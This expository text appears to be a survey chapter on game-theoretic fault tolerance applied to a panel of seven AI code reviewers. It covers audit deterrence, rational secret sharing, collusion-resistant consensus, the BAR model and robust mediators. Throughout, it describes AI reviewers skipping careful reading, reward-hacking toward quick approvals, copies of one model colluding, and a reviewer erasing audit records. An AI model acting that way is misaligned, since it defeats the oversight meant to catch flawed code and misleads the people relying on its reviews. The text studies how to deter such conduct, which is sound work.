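### Rare flaws, and auditors with motives of their own

Successful deterrence can remove the reason to keep checking. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, study this problem in blockchains, shared ledgers whose participants check one another's work. If the checkers are careful, nobody gains by submitting false work. But if nobody submits any, a checker can approve everything unread and never be wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove that if checkers report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking costs something, then no payment scheme can make honesty by everyone an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning without random choices.

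One remedy is for the company to plant flaws in a share s of the changes. If it always catches a reviewer that approves a flawed plant, reading is worthwhile when c ≤ s·L, so one change in five must be a plant with L = 5, and about one in twelve with L = 12.5. The company knows the right answer to each plant, so it doesn't need an engineer to audit the vote. But it has to pay seven reviewers to read changes it will discard, and the reviewers must be unable to tell plants from real changes.

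Auditors may have motives as well. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model one AI system that solves problems and another that decides whether to audit the answers. Suppose each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, each catch raises it by 10, and there are no false alarms. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than one answer in ten is bad. If the solver gains 1 from each bad answer but loses 5 when an audit catches it, it benefits from giving bad answers whenever the auditor checks fewer than one in five.

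In the only equilibrium, the solver behaves well 90 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 20 per cent of the answers. If the designer doubles the solver's penalty to 10, the audit rate falls to 10 per cent, but the solver behaves well no more often than before. Agarwal and colleagues add that the two systems may not settle at this equilibrium, because each keeps adjusting to the other.

They respond by changing the rewards repeatedly as the two systems learn. In a test with a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 per cent, while with fixed rewards it stayed near 60 per cent. On a separate set of problems, the solver again made fewer errors but declined to answer much more often, so it solved fewer problems than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. Each figure comes from a single training run.

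An easier solution is for the company to commit to an audit rate and let a random number generator choose which votes to audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses audits of people who may misreport their circumstances to obtain a benefit. In its model, the authority commits to its audit probabilities before anyone reports, and larger penalties can then only help it. This differs from Agarwal and colleagues' result because a fixed audit rate does not fall when the reviewers start to behave well.

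### Why selfish agents can be harder to handle than honest ones

Honest agents can pool what they know in one step, but rational agents may not be able to. Halpern and Teague showed this with secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. A dealer splits a secret number into n shares, so that any m of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. Suppose three agents each hold one share of a key that authorises releases, and recovering the key takes all three shares. Honest agents would broadcast their shares simultaneously, and everyone would have the key.

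Now suppose each agent wants the key and, as a lesser preference, wants as few others as possible to have it. If the other two broadcast, an agent that stays silent learns the key alone. If either of the others stays silent, it loses nothing by staying silent too. Silence is therefore never worse than broadcasting and sometimes better (it "weakly dominates" broadcasting), so all three agents stay silent and none of them gets the key.

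Halpern and Teague proved that repeating the exchange does not help if everyone knows an upper limit on the number of rounds. Repetition lets agents stop cooperating with anyone who withheld a share, but after the last possible round there is no later round in which to punish silence, so nobody sends anything in it. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. The proof assumes that agents discard weakly dominated strategies, then discard any others that become weakly dominated as a result, and so on.

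Cooperation returns if nobody knows which round will reveal the key. In a simplified version of Halpern and Teague's protocol, the dealer issues fresh shares each round, and each agent tosses a coin and sends its share only on heads. The agents have to reveal their coins afterwards, so a cheat cannot hide. An agent that has heads but stays silent learns the key alone if the other two also have heads, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the others notice and stop for good, and nobody gets the key. Cheating does not pay as long as

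¼·u(only this agent has the key) + ¾·u(nobody has it) < u(everyone has it).

If the key is worth 1 to an agent when everyone has it and 0 when nobody does, the condition holds as long as having it alone is worth less than 4.

This version fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the third agent receives two shares, adds its own and is the only one with the key. In the full protocol, the agents exchange scrambled information about their tosses that reveals only whether the number of heads is odd. If it is odd, each agent whose coin landed heads sends its share. Either all three agents then send or only one does, and a sender cannot tell which.

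The designer chooses α, the probability of heads. When an agent is due to send, the chance that the other two are also sending is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). The protocol takes 5/α³ rounds of messages on average, while three honest agents need one. If having the key alone is worth 2, α must be below 1/2, so the agents need more than 40 rounds on average. If it is worth 10, α must be below 1/4, and the average is more than 320.

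Halpern and Teague proved that no such protocol exists for two agents whose shares are both necessary. Their own protocol also requires messages to arrive on a common schedule. *Rational Secret Sharing over an Asynchronous Broadcast Channel with Information Theoretic Security* (2011) relaxes the timing requirement by hiding the real secret at a random position in a list of decoys.

A known last round also weakens the company's penalty if that penalty is to replace the reviewer. Suppose each future review is worth 0.5 to the reviewer. If the reviewer knows its retirement date, it loses less than 12.5 by being replaced once fewer than 25 reviews remain, and nothing at the last one. If the company instead gives each reviewer a 2 per cent chance of retirement after every review, the reviewer always has 49 more reviews ahead of it on average, so it would lose 24.5 by being replaced.

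### Agreement when all the others collude

A protocol may also have to withstand a coalition. Afek, Harel and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus in Equilibrium*, ask whether n agents can agree on a value when n − 1 of them may collude to get the value they prefer. Each agent starts with an input of 0 or 1, and the decision must be some agent's input. Afek and colleagues prove that the decision must be the XOR of all the inputs, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even.

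The proof can be illustrated with seven agents, six of which collude. The six can pretend to have any inputs, so if some pretended inputs made a decision of 1 more likely, a coalition that wanted 1 would choose them. The probability of deciding 1 must therefore be the same whatever inputs the six claim. Afek and colleagues show that this probability must be one half, and that the probability that the seventh agent's input is 1 must also be one half.

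Suppose the six all claim 0. If the seventh agent also has 0, the decision must be 0, because nobody has a 1. To bring the overall chance of a 1 to one half, the decision must be 1 whenever the seventh agent has 1. So a single 1 among the seven inputs produces a 1. If the six then claim one 1 and five 0s, the same argument shows that a second 1 must turn the decision back to 0, and each further 1 reverses it again.

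This works only for odd n. If n is even and every agent's input is 1, the XOR is 0, which is no agent's input. It is also impossible with more than two values. With two values, protocols exist for any n if the coalition has at most n − 2 members. The agents must commit to their inputs before learning the others', or the last to speak would choose the outcome. The result assumes that no agent prefers a failed protocol to an unwelcome decision, so it does not cover saboteurs. Withstanding both coalitions and faults requires further conditions.

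The XOR rule would be a bad way to review software. A change would go live if one reviewer approved it and six rejected it, but not if six approved it and one rejected it. The rule withstands a coalition of six because the seventh input acts as a fair coin that the coalition cannot predict. Random inputs are fine for choosing between two equally good options, but reviewers' votes are useful only if they depend on the code.

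### What the guarantee assumes

These results assume that the designer knows the agents' utilities, that the agents calculate well, that penalties reach them, and that everyone plays the intended equilibrium. A mistake about utilities can affect every agent at once. If reading lowers a reviewer's utility by 3 rather than 1, the penalty of 12.5 is too small and all seven reviewers have a reason to skip it. A safety margin helps, since a penalty of 40 would be enough for any loss up to 3.2. Halpern and Teague likewise need only a rough idea of the utilities, because any sufficiently small α will do. But a margin cannot protect against an aim the designer has not thought of, such as a scheming reviewer's.

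Agents may also calculate badly. A reviewer that believes the audit rate is 5 per cent rather than 10 will expect a penalty of 0.5 for skipping and will skip. Halpern gives an example in which careful calculation is not worth the effort. A player sees a very long number and can either guess whether it is prime, winning $10 if right and losing $10 if wrong, or say nothing and take $1. The only Nash equilibrium is to give the right answer, but most people would take the dollar.

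The effort of finding a profitable deviation can also help the designer. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount, ε, by deviating, and an agent may not bother to look for so small a gain. With a penalty of 12 instead of 12.5, a reviewer gains only 0.04 by skipping a change. This is less reassuring when AI agents handle thousands of changes, since an agent that finds the deviation once can repeat it on every change.

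Penalties only work on agents that care about avoiding them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises this objection to using the usual rewards and punishments on AI agents, which have no natural interest in money. Designers could give them one, but that would create the conflict of interest that incentives are meant to resolve. The paper also points out that many AI failures come from a lack of competence rather than motivation. A reviewer that reads a change carefully but misunderstands it will make the same mistake however large L is. Experiments are needed to find out whether penalties change what AI agents do.

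Finally, a protocol may have several equilibria. Suppose the company saved on engineers by penalising any reviewer that disagreed with the majority. There might be an equilibrium in which every reviewer reads carefully, but there is also one in which they all approve everything unread, because a reviewer that found a flaw would be the only one to reject and would be penalised. Halpern notes that players who meet only once have no way of knowing which of several equilibria the others will play.

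Dominant strategies avoid this problem. When the company audits randomly chosen votes against the code itself, a reviewer's risk does not depend on the other votes. If the deterrence condition holds, reading is better than skipping whatever the other six do. But dominant strategies are not always available. Halpern cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that in a vote among three or more options, some voter will sometimes do better by misstating its preferences, unless one voter dictates the result. The theorem does not apply to a vote to approve or reject, but it would if the company added a third outcome, such as sending the change back for revision.

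Where no dominant strategy exists, the designer can plan for the worst equilibrium. Das and colleagues assume that agents will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the authority, and they give an efficient method for finding near-optimal audit rates under that assumption. Exactly optimal rates may not exist, because agents are indifferent at the borderline rate and lie in the worst equilibrium, so the authority has to audit slightly more. The method also requires a penalty at least as large as the payment an agent could obtain by lying, so it does not apply to the reviewer with 1,000 to gain and at most 5 to lose.

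## The Byzantine-altruistic-rational model

Aiyer and colleagues designed their mixed model for services that many owners run together, with nobody in charge. Their example is a backup service whose members keep copies of one another's files. They imagined three groups of users: 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory, and 50 charities with refurbished computers. Any user might install altered software that saves disk space by deleting other people's files, and a few of the computers will break.

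A trusted authority decides who may join and ties each member to one cryptographic key, so nobody can join repeatedly under invented names. This makes it reasonable to bound the number of broken or malicious members, and it lets members remember who cheated them. The seven reviewers are also a closed group, because the company chooses them.

### Three classes of participant

Aiyer and colleagues sort the participating computers, which they call nodes, into three classes:

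- An altruistic node follows the protocol exactly, even when deviating would pay.
- A rational node maximises its benefit according to a known utility function, and it deviates if and only if this raises its net utility. The function counts costs, such as storage and bandwidth, as well as benefits.
- A Byzantine node may deviate in any way and for any reason.

The Byzantine class includes nodes that calculate correctly but optimise a utility function the designer doesn't know, such as one that values harming other users. It also includes nodes that collude, even if each seeks only its own profit. The rational class is therefore limited to nodes that act alone and optimise a utility function the designer has specified.

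In this model, an "altruistic" node follows the protocol. Wong, Levy and colleagues, in *Regret-freedom isn't free* (2011), replaced the word with "acquiescent" because readers might confuse these nodes with ones that break the protocol out of generosity, which are Byzantine. For example, if the protocol allows a reviewer only to vote, a reviewer that finds a bug and rewrites the code itself is Byzantine, even if the repair is good.

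Rational nodes must also satisfy four assumptions. They benefit in the long run from taking part, since otherwise they would leave and the service would stop. They are pessimistic, so each one expects the full number of Byzantine nodes to be present and to do whatever hurts it most. They follow the protocol if it is a Nash equilibrium, even if deviating would serve them equally well. Finally, they do not collude. Under these assumptions, Aiyer and colleagues promise safety and liveness to every node that is not Byzantine, even if no node is altruistic.

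Martin (2006) relaxed the definition of a rational node in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Beyond* by replacing the single known utility function with a known set of them. The designer then doesn't need to know which function applies to which node, as long as the protocol suits every function in the set.

### Why seven agents withstand one fault instead of two

Aiyer and colleagues adapted PBFT, which withstands two arbitrary faults with seven participants. Their version withstands at most (n − 2)/3 such faults among n agents, so it withstands only one Byzantine agent out of seven and needs eight agents to withstand two.

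The extra agent is there because of a conflict of interest. In PBFT, one primary proposes everybody's requests, but a selfish primary has no reason to pass on requests that benefit others. Aiyer and colleagues therefore give each node a turn as the sender, when it may propose its own command. The nodes can only adopt that command or, if the sender is faulty or slow, record a default value. No other node can substitute its own command, so none has a reason to sabotage the sender for that purpose.

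When a sender is slow, the other nodes want to finish the turn quickly so that they can take their own turns. The sender wants them to adopt its command instead of the default, and it could delay the decision until they do. The protocol therefore excludes the sender after its first attempt, and the others must finish without it. All f Byzantine nodes may be among those others, so the usual rule requires 3f + 1 of them, or 3f + 2 nodes including the sender. With seven agents, excluding the sender leaves six, one too few to withstand two faults.

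This requirement applies to one protocol, and tolerating selfish agents does not always require an extra participant. Martin's thesis describes a broadcast protocol that needs only 2f + 1 nodes, so seven nodes can withstand three Byzantine ones. *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (Martin, 2007) gives another that needs f + 3, so seven nodes can withstand four. Both rely on signatures and on messages arriving on a common schedule, whereas the 2005 protocol stays safe however late messages arrive.

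### Exact compliance or intact guarantees

A designer can aim for either of two standards. A protocol is incentive-compatible Byzantine fault tolerant (IC-BFT) if it guarantees safety and liveness and it is in every rational node's best interest to follow it exactly. A protocol is Byzantine-altruistic-rational tolerant (BART) if safety and liveness hold under all rational deviations. Every IC-BFT protocol is also BART, but a BART protocol may let rational nodes deviate. Suppose the company tells its reviewers to read the documentation as well as the code. If selfish reviewers skip the documentation and the system still keeps its guarantees, the protocol is BART but not IC-BFT.

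To prove that a protocol is IC-BFT, Aiyer and colleagues first show that it works when every non-Byzantine node follows it. They then go through every message and show that a node gains nothing by leaving it out, changing its contents, or sending it early or late, and that it gains nothing by sending extra messages. This is feasible because the protocol has few kinds of message. A reviewer's written report can vary in too many ways to check each one, so the company could apply the method to votes and timings but hardly to the reasoning behind them.

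### Proofs, silence and penance

Some misbehaviour leaves evidence. Suppose a node signs a promise to store a file with a particular digest, then answers a request for the file with a signed message containing different data. Anyone can compare the two messages and see that the node broke its promise. Aiyer and colleagues call such evidence a proof of misbehaviour, and in their backup service the other members evict the node when they have one.

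Failure to respond is harder to punish, because a node accused of it can claim that it was never asked. The protocol therefore lets each node retaliate by itself. Each node keeps a queue for every other node, in which the messages it will send alternate with gaps for the messages it expects. It sends nothing beyond a gap until the right message has filled it.

With seven nodes, one of them Byzantine, the basic version of the protocol requires a sender to hear from five of the other six. A node that skips one message to save bandwidth stops getting replies from the node it skipped. If the Byzantine node also stays silent, only four nodes reply, and the sender cannot get its next command adopted. A pessimistic node expects this, so it sends every message.

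A node may also exploit a choice that the protocol allows. After a timeout, a node should pass on the sender's command if it received one and otherwise report that it received nothing. The report would normally be shorter than the command, so a selfish node would always claim to have received nothing, and nobody could prove that it lied. Aiyer and colleagues pad the report to the length of the longest possible command, so that lying saves no bandwidth. The company has a similar problem if a rejection requires a written explanation while an approval takes one word. It could ask for an equally detailed report with either vote.

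Lateness calls for another device, which Aiyer and colleagues call penance:

1. Each node notes which colleagues' timeout messages arrive much earlier or later than its own clock leads it to expect.
2. When its turn as sender comes, it attaches these notes to its proposal.
3. Once the nodes have agreed on the proposal, each node named in the notes must send a penance message to everyone except the sender. Its colleagues stop dealing with it until it does.

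The penance message is large enough that a late node uses more resources sending it than it can expect to save by being late. The sender doesn't receive the message, because handling it would use the sender's own resources and give the sender a reason not to report lateness.

With these devices, the nodes maintain a shared log that works like one honest participant, the witness. If a node sends its request through the witness, everyone can tell whether the recipient answered, so the recipient can be punished for not answering. Sending whole files this way is slow, so a node normally registers a short summary with the witness and then deals with the recipient directly. The recipient has a reason to cooperate, because otherwise the full request will come through the witness and take more resources to answer. This shortcut reduced the time needed to store a 2-megabyte file by 40 per cent and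 the traffic by a factor of five.

The witness also ensures that audits are done. An audit benefits every member but takes effort, so selfish nodes would leave it to one another. The witness therefore requires each node to complete an audit at regular intervals and treats a missing one as misbehaviour. Each node must also regularly submit either a proof of misbehaviour or a statement that it has none. Sending the statement takes at least as much effort as sending a proof, so a node saves no effort by overlooking a cheat.

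The company could avoid most of these mechanisms if it trusts its release program, which already receives every vote and can record which reviewers were late or silent.

### The backup prototype

Aiyer and colleagues built the backup service, BAR-B, and tested it on 11 computers. BAR-B splits each file into pieces so that the owner can recover it even if three nodes fail. Storing 100 megabytes took 219 seconds, retrieving them took 90 seconds, and recovering them after a disk failure took just under six minutes. The shared log handled about 15 requests per second.

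BAR-B's log took just under 60 milliseconds per decision with five nodes and about 175 with 23, while PBFT took 15 on weaker machines. Aiyer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to digital signatures, which their protocol needs but PBFT can largely replace with faster authentication codes. The delay hardly matters for a backup service, and it would matter even less for AI reviewers that spend minutes reading each change.

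Auditing a system that held up to 40 gigabytes took only 38 megabytes of traffic, about a thousandth of the data, because the auditor compares signed lists of who stores what instead of the files themselves. The company's engineers have no comparable shortcut for checking whether an approval was right.

These experiments measured speed, mostly without failures, and included no selfish users. The claim that such users would comply therefore rests on the proofs and the four assumptions about rational nodes. *BAR Gossip* (Li, Clement and colleagues, 2006) applied the same model to streaming data between users' computers, where delays matter much more.

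### How small savings break agreement

When Aiyer and colleagues published their model, they argued that selfish behaviour could break existing fault-tolerant protocols, but nobody had documented a case. Clement, Li and colleagues documented one in *BAR Primer* (2008), using a message-optimal broadcast protocol by Dolev and Strong. In this protocol, a leader signs a value and sends it to every node. When a node first receives the value, it adds its signature and relays the value to every node that has not yet signed. After f + 1 rounds, a node that has received exactly one value accepts it; otherwise, the node concludes that the leader is faulty.

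In a system of seven nodes, two of them Byzantine, a lazy leader can send its value to three nodes instead of six. At least one of the three is not Byzantine and will relay the value to all the rest, so the broadcast still succeeds. A lazy node that relays another node's value can send it to two nodes instead of five. Either shortcut is safe if every other node follows the protocol, so following it is not an equilibrium.

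Suppose all five non-Byzantine nodes are lazy. The leader sends its value to one of the others and to the two Byzantine nodes, which stay silent. The node that received the value relays it to only two others, which may be the same two Byzantine nodes. The leader and this one node accept the value, while the remaining three receive nothing and conclude that the leader is faulty. The five nodes fail to agree, although the number of Byzantine nodes is within the bound.

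This can happen even when every node cares about the result. In his thesis, Martin finds the same failure in an older protocol of Lamport's, with nodes that benefit only from broadcasts in which agreement and the other guarantees hold. Each node correctly calculates that skipping its own work does no harm as long as the others do theirs. Seven reviewers who all want safe releases could make the same calculation and each leave the careful reading to the other six.

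Clement and colleagues repair the protocol with the devices from 2005. In every broadcast, each node must send exactly two messages to every other node, using dummy messages when it has nothing to relay, so a missing message is always noticeable. If a node fails to send one, the intended recipient permanently stops sending it messages. This would be a weak punishment by itself, because the offender no longer has to send that node anything either. The offender therefore also owes a penance to each of the remaining nodes whenever the node that cut it off leads.

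The penances exactly cancel what a node saves by dropping colleagues. Over seven broadcasts, with each of the seven nodes leading once, a node owes each of its six colleagues 14 messages, or 84 in total. If it drops one colleague, it saves 14 messages but owes a penance to each of the other five. Each penance is the size of 2.8 ordinary messages, so the five add up to 14. Dropping a second colleague also leaves the total at 84.

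The only way left to save is to drop everyone and send nothing, which also means giving up nearly all the benefits. Clement and colleagues prove that following the protocol is an equilibrium if

β + (n − 1)·b ≥ C,

where b is the benefit of a successful broadcast, β is the extra benefit of having one's own value accepted, and C is the cost of the messages, here 84. If β and b are equal, each must be worth at least 12 messages.

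### Using the agents that volunteer

If a protocol is designed so that every rational node does best by following it exactly, it cannot require more of altruistic nodes than of rational ones. Martin's 2007 paper removes this limitation. Altruistic nodes follow the suggested protocol, while each rational node may choose from a set of permitted protocols, which Martin calls its rational envelope. The designer has to prove that the guarantees hold whatever the rational nodes choose from this set, and that no rational node gains by going outside it.

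Martin's example is a broadcast protocol in which nodes report whether they are busy or idle. Work is a tenth as burdensome for an idle node as for a busy one, so the protocol favors idle nodes when assigning the extra job of relaying messages. Nobody can check these reports. Altruistic nodes tell the truth, and rational nodes always claim to be busy, which the envelope permits. If all nodes are rational, they share the relaying equally. Each altruistic node that joins takes over some of the work when it is idle, which lowers the total burden. The guarantees hold even if there are no altruistic nodes.

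The company could use the same idea for optional work, inviting reviewers to run an extra security test when they have spare computing time and letting them decline without giving a reason. This is safe if the release rule already works when everybody declines. It becomes dangerous if the company lowers the quorum because it has come to expect the extra tests, since the guarantee would then depend on altruism that the company cannot verify.

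### Why no strategy is best against every fault

Instead of assuming that rational nodes are pessimistic, a stricter designer might require that a rational node never regret following the protocol, whichever nodes turn out to be Byzantine and whatever they do. Wong and colleagues call this regret-freedom and compare it to car insurance, where no decision is best in every case. Buying insurance is a waste of money if nobody ever steals the car, a good decision if somebody does, and a terrible one if an eccentric millionaire would have given $1,000,000 to anyone who went through life uninsured.

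They prove that no protocol in which nodes communicate can be regret-free if sending a message lowers the sender's utility and the sender cannot prove that it sent the message. If the recipient has already crashed, the first node to send a message would have done better not to send it, since nobody could have told the difference. In such settings, the result also rules out (k, t)-robustness, a demanding equilibrium concept that covers coalitions as well.

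Knowing more about the faults helps little. If the nodes know which of them are Byzantine, the only regret-free equilibria are those in which rational nodes never send the Byzantine nodes anything. If they know that the Byzantine nodes will crash at the start but not which nodes are Byzantine, no regret-free equilibrium exists.

The theorem assumes that no trusted party monitors the messages. The company's situation is different, because random audits with a large enough penalty make careful reading a dominant strategy, even when some other reviewers are Byzantine.

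Where no such monitor exists, Wong and colleagues suggest requiring only that each node do what is best for it given its expectations about faults. They call this being regret-brave. In one version, nodes are pessimistic, as in the 2005 model, and each chooses the strategy with the best worst case. In the other, each node assigns probabilities to different faults and maximises its expected utility.

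They illustrate both with a game in which nodes repeatedly decide whether to send each other messages, and a node benefits from a round only if enough others send it one. Suppose there are seven nodes, at most two of them Byzantine, each node needs messages from four others, and the next round counts 90 per cent as much as the current one. Wong and colleagues assume that a successful round is worth more than 14 times what a node loses by sending a message, which is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium for a pessimistic node. If the next round counted only half as much as the current one, a successful round would have to be worth 30 times that loss.

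Nodes that assign probabilities to the number of faults may need a larger benefit. In one of the paper's examples, Byzantine nodes either stay silent throughout or, after a silent first round, send messages only to nodes that have sent them none. Receiving a message costs as much as sending one, so the second kind punishes nodes that withhold messages. By the paper's formula, a benefit of about 24 times the message cost is enough if a node puts the chance of two Byzantine nodes at 75 per cent. At 15 per cent, the figure rises to about 103 times, though in both cases a smaller benefit might also be enough. The figure rises because spare messages protect against faults, so a node that expects few faults also expects the group to manage without its contribution.

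The pessimism assumption therefore makes the designer's task easier. An AI reviewer that trusts the other six reviewers has more reason to skip its own work than one that distrusts them, unless audits hold it accountable for its own vote.

### Sorting the seven reviewers

Suppose the company treats one reviewer as Byzantine, without knowing which, and the other six as rational. It then has to check that the voting rule works when one reviewer votes arbitrarily, and that the penalties deter each of the other six however that reviewer behaves. With a trusted counter and a quorum of five, a good change can still pass if one reviewer rejects everything and another rejects the change by mistake. The release program finishes the count, so the company does not need to add an agent to resolve the sender's conflict of interest.

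Deciding which class a reviewer belongs in is hard because a rational reviewer behaves exactly like an altruistic one unless it would gain by deviating. The company can avoid the question by treating every obedient reviewer as rational, as Aiyer and colleagues do. If some of them are altruistic, the only harm is a few unnecessary audits.

Bugs raise a different problem. The model assigns each node to one class, but an AI reviewer may judge 95 changes correctly and misread the next five, and on those five it is in effect Byzantine. A bound of one must then mean that at most one of the seven reviewers errs on any single change, which is a stronger claim than that only one of them is unreliable.

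The class of a reward-hacking reviewer depends on what the company knows about its aims. Suppose developers' marks have trained all seven reviewers to approve changes quickly. If the company knows that the reviewers pursue marks, they are rational, and it can change how developers award them. If it wrongly believes that they mainly want to avoid replacement, the same seven reviewers are optimising an unknown utility function and all count as Byzantine, far above the bound of one. Martin's set of utility functions offers some protection, because the company can list several plausible aims, such as high marks, little effort and continued use, and check that its penalties work for each. However, a reviewer whose aim is not on the list still counts as Byzantine.

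Copies of one model are also hard to classify. If they arrange their votes together, they are colluding and therefore Byzantine. If each separately concludes that it gains by not reading a change, they are rational, however similar their votes are. But a copy might also expect the other six to decide as it does, and so compare the outcome if all seven skip the change with the outcome if all seven read it. The Nash condition doesn't cover this comparison, because it concerns only what one agent gains by deviating while the others stay as they are.

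The assumption of a long-term benefit may be the hardest to transfer. A member evicted from the backup service loses access to its backups, so the other members can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it. A reviewer gets nothing comparable from reviewing. If reading code is only a burden to it, refusing to send it further changes would reward the behaviour the company wants to stop. The company would first have to establish that the reviewer values something the company can take away.

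## Equilibria that withstand coalitions and faults together

The Byzantine-altruistic-rational model counts colluding agents as arbitrary faults, so every colluder uses up part of the fault bound. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, count colluders separately. They use k for the size of the largest coalition of rational agents that a design must withstand, and t for the number of agents that may do anything.

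### Resilience, immunity and robustness

Let σ be the strategies that the protocol recommends, and let uᵢ be the expected utility of agent i.

- A protocol is k-resilient if no coalition C of up to k agents can benefit any of its members by deviating. For every such coalition, every alternative strategy τ and every member i, uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ by C, σ by the rest).
- A protocol is t-immune if no group T of up to t agents can harm anyone outside the group. For every such group, every strategy τ and every agent i outside T, uᵢ(τ by T, σ by the rest) ≥ uᵢ(σ).
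- A protocol is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and stays k-resilient whatever the t agents do. For every C and T with no members in common, all strategies φ and τ, and every member i of C, uᵢ(τ by T, σ by the rest) ≥ uᵢ(φ by C, τ by T, σ by the rest).

A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but it may not be 2-resilient. Consider a version of a game from Halpern with seven players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. If all of them choose 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get nothing instead of 1, but it isn't 2-resilient, because two players who switched together would double their payoffs.

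A single irrational player can ruin other equilibria. At Halpern's bargaining table, for example, everyone else gets nothing if one person leaves. *Gamu Blue* (Taweel, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2024) describes a similar case in a wireless network. Every node gains 2 if at least one node forwards a message, and each node that forwards it loses 1. It is an equilibrium for exactly one node to forward the message, because the forwarder gets 1 and would get 0 if it stopped, while the others get 2 and would get 1 if they also forwarded it. But if the forwarder breaks down, everyone gets 0, so the equilibrium is not 1-immune.

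A protocol can also be immune without being resilient. Taweel and colleagues analyse a scheme in which an employer gives three contractors the same computation and compares their answers. Doing the computation properly costs a contractor 10, while a shortcut costs 5 and gives the right answer half the time. Each contractor earns 20 if the answers match. If they differ, the lazy contractors pay a fine and fund bounties for the diligent ones. When all three are diligent, each nets 10. Laziness by the others can only raise a diligent contractor's payoff, to 20 on average, so the others cannot harm that contractor.

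Two of the contractors can still exploit the scheme. If one is lazy on purpose, the other can collect the bounty and get 20 instead of 10. The lazy one's expected payoff falls to −16.25, a loss far larger than its partner's gain, so a pair that pooled its earnings would not do this. If all three take the shortcut, their answers match and each gets 15. A company that checked its seven reviewers only by comparing their votes would have the same weakness.

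Abraham and colleagues treat the first kind of collusion as a failure even though one partner loses. They reason that one member may threaten, pay or control the others, as when somebody hijacks several machines in a network. Taweel and colleagues also cover the alternative, ℓ-repellence. It requires only that no coalition of up to ℓ members can raise its total payoff, which suits agents that share an aim and don't care which of them benefits.

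A protocol can be resilient and immune without being robust. Suppose one reviewer can erase the audit records. While the records exist, no reviewer gains by skipping a change, and erasing them doesn't harm the reviewers that read carefully. But once a faulty reviewer has erased them, another reviewer gains by skipping a change. The protocol is 1-resilient and 1-immune but not (1,1)-robust.

Coalition members may also gain just by talking to each other. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) gives an example, simplified here, in which one player knows the result of a coin toss and another may guess it. Both players receive 5 if the guess is right, lose 5 if it is wrong, and receive 1 if the second player declines to guess. A blind guess is worth 0 on average, so the second player declines. If the first player can send a single message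 revealing the result, guessing is worth 5. The paper's definitions therefore let coalition members communicate freely, even where the protocol gives them no channel. A company that tests its reviewers separately could miss a deviation that becomes worthwhile only when two of them can communicate through a shared workspace.

For a small group, a program such as Gamu Blue, built by Taweel and colleagues, can check these properties by trying every coalition and every combination of moves. For example, seven reviewers that each either read or skip have only 128 combinations of moves. The reliability of the result depends on how accurate the table of moves and payoffs is.

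### Replacing a trusted mediator

A robust protocol is often easy to design if the agents have a mediator, a trusted party that receives their messages and sends back advice. A mediator solves the Byzantine generals problem, because the commander tells the mediator his order and the mediator passes the same order to everyone. The company's release program is the mediator for the seven reviewers. If the reviewers belonged to several companies that could not agree on whose program to trust, they would have no mediator.

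Abraham and colleagues asked in 2006 when agents can replace a mediator by talking among themselves. Economists call such conversation cheap talk, because messages affect payoffs only through what the agents do afterwards. The replacement succeeds if, for any private information the agents hold, it leads to the same actions with the same probabilities as the mediator did, and if it is (k,t)-robust whenever the version with the mediator was.

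The method builds on Shamir's secret sharing. Each agent splits its private information into shares and distributes them, and the agents then compute the mediator's advice from the shares without revealing the information itself. The number of agents this takes depends on how many shares the group can afford to lose:

1. The k colluders and t arbitrary agents may pool their shares. Recovering a secret must therefore take at least k + t + 1 shares, or they could read everyone's information.
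2. A missing share costs the group one share. A false share costs two, because the group needs one true share to replace it and another to show which of the conflicting values is wrong.
3. If all k + t agents may send false shares, the group needs (k + t + 1) + 2(k + t) agents, which is 3k + 3t + 1.

The designer can reduce this number by deterring the colluders from lying. This requires a punishment strategy, which leaves every deviating agent worse off than in equilibrium as long as all but k + t agents adopt it. In secret sharing, the punishment is to stop sending shares. The designer adds check values that expose a false share with high probability, and uses the agents' utilities to decide how high that probability must be. A rational colluder may then withhold its share but won't falsify it, so the group needs one extra share for each colluder at this stage instead of two. The t arbitrary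 agents aren't deterred by punishment, so the group still needs two extra shares for each of them. The total falls to (k + t + 1) + k + 2t, or 2k + 3t + 1.

Broadcast, which guarantees that everyone hears the same message, also lets the group expose almost any false share, whoever sent it, and treat it as missing. This makes 2k + 2t + 1 agents enough without a punishment strategy. The result is approximate because a false share occasionally escapes detection, so an agent may gain up to a small amount ε by deviating.

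Cryptography lowers the number of agents needed further if the agents lack the computing power to break it. More than k + 3t agents are then enough for an approximate result. If the agents also start with a public-key infrastructure, a trusted directory that links each agent to its cryptographic key, more than k + t are enough. Abraham and colleagues revised these thresholds from the 2006 paper, and the table applies them to seven agents.

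| What the designer can rely on | Number of agents must exceed | Largest k for seven agents if t = 0 | If t = 1 | If t = 2 | Agents needed for k = 2 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | 3k + 3t | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Known utilities and a punishment strategy | 2k + 3t | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Broadcast (approximate) | 2k + 2t | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Cryptography (approximate) | k + 3t | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
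| Cryptography and a key directory (approximate) | k + t | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

An entry of 0 means that the guarantee doesn't cover any agent that deviates for gain, so it holds only if all the non-faulty agents follow the protocol willingly. With only private messages, a protocol needs ten agents to withstand two arbitrary faults and one selfish agent.

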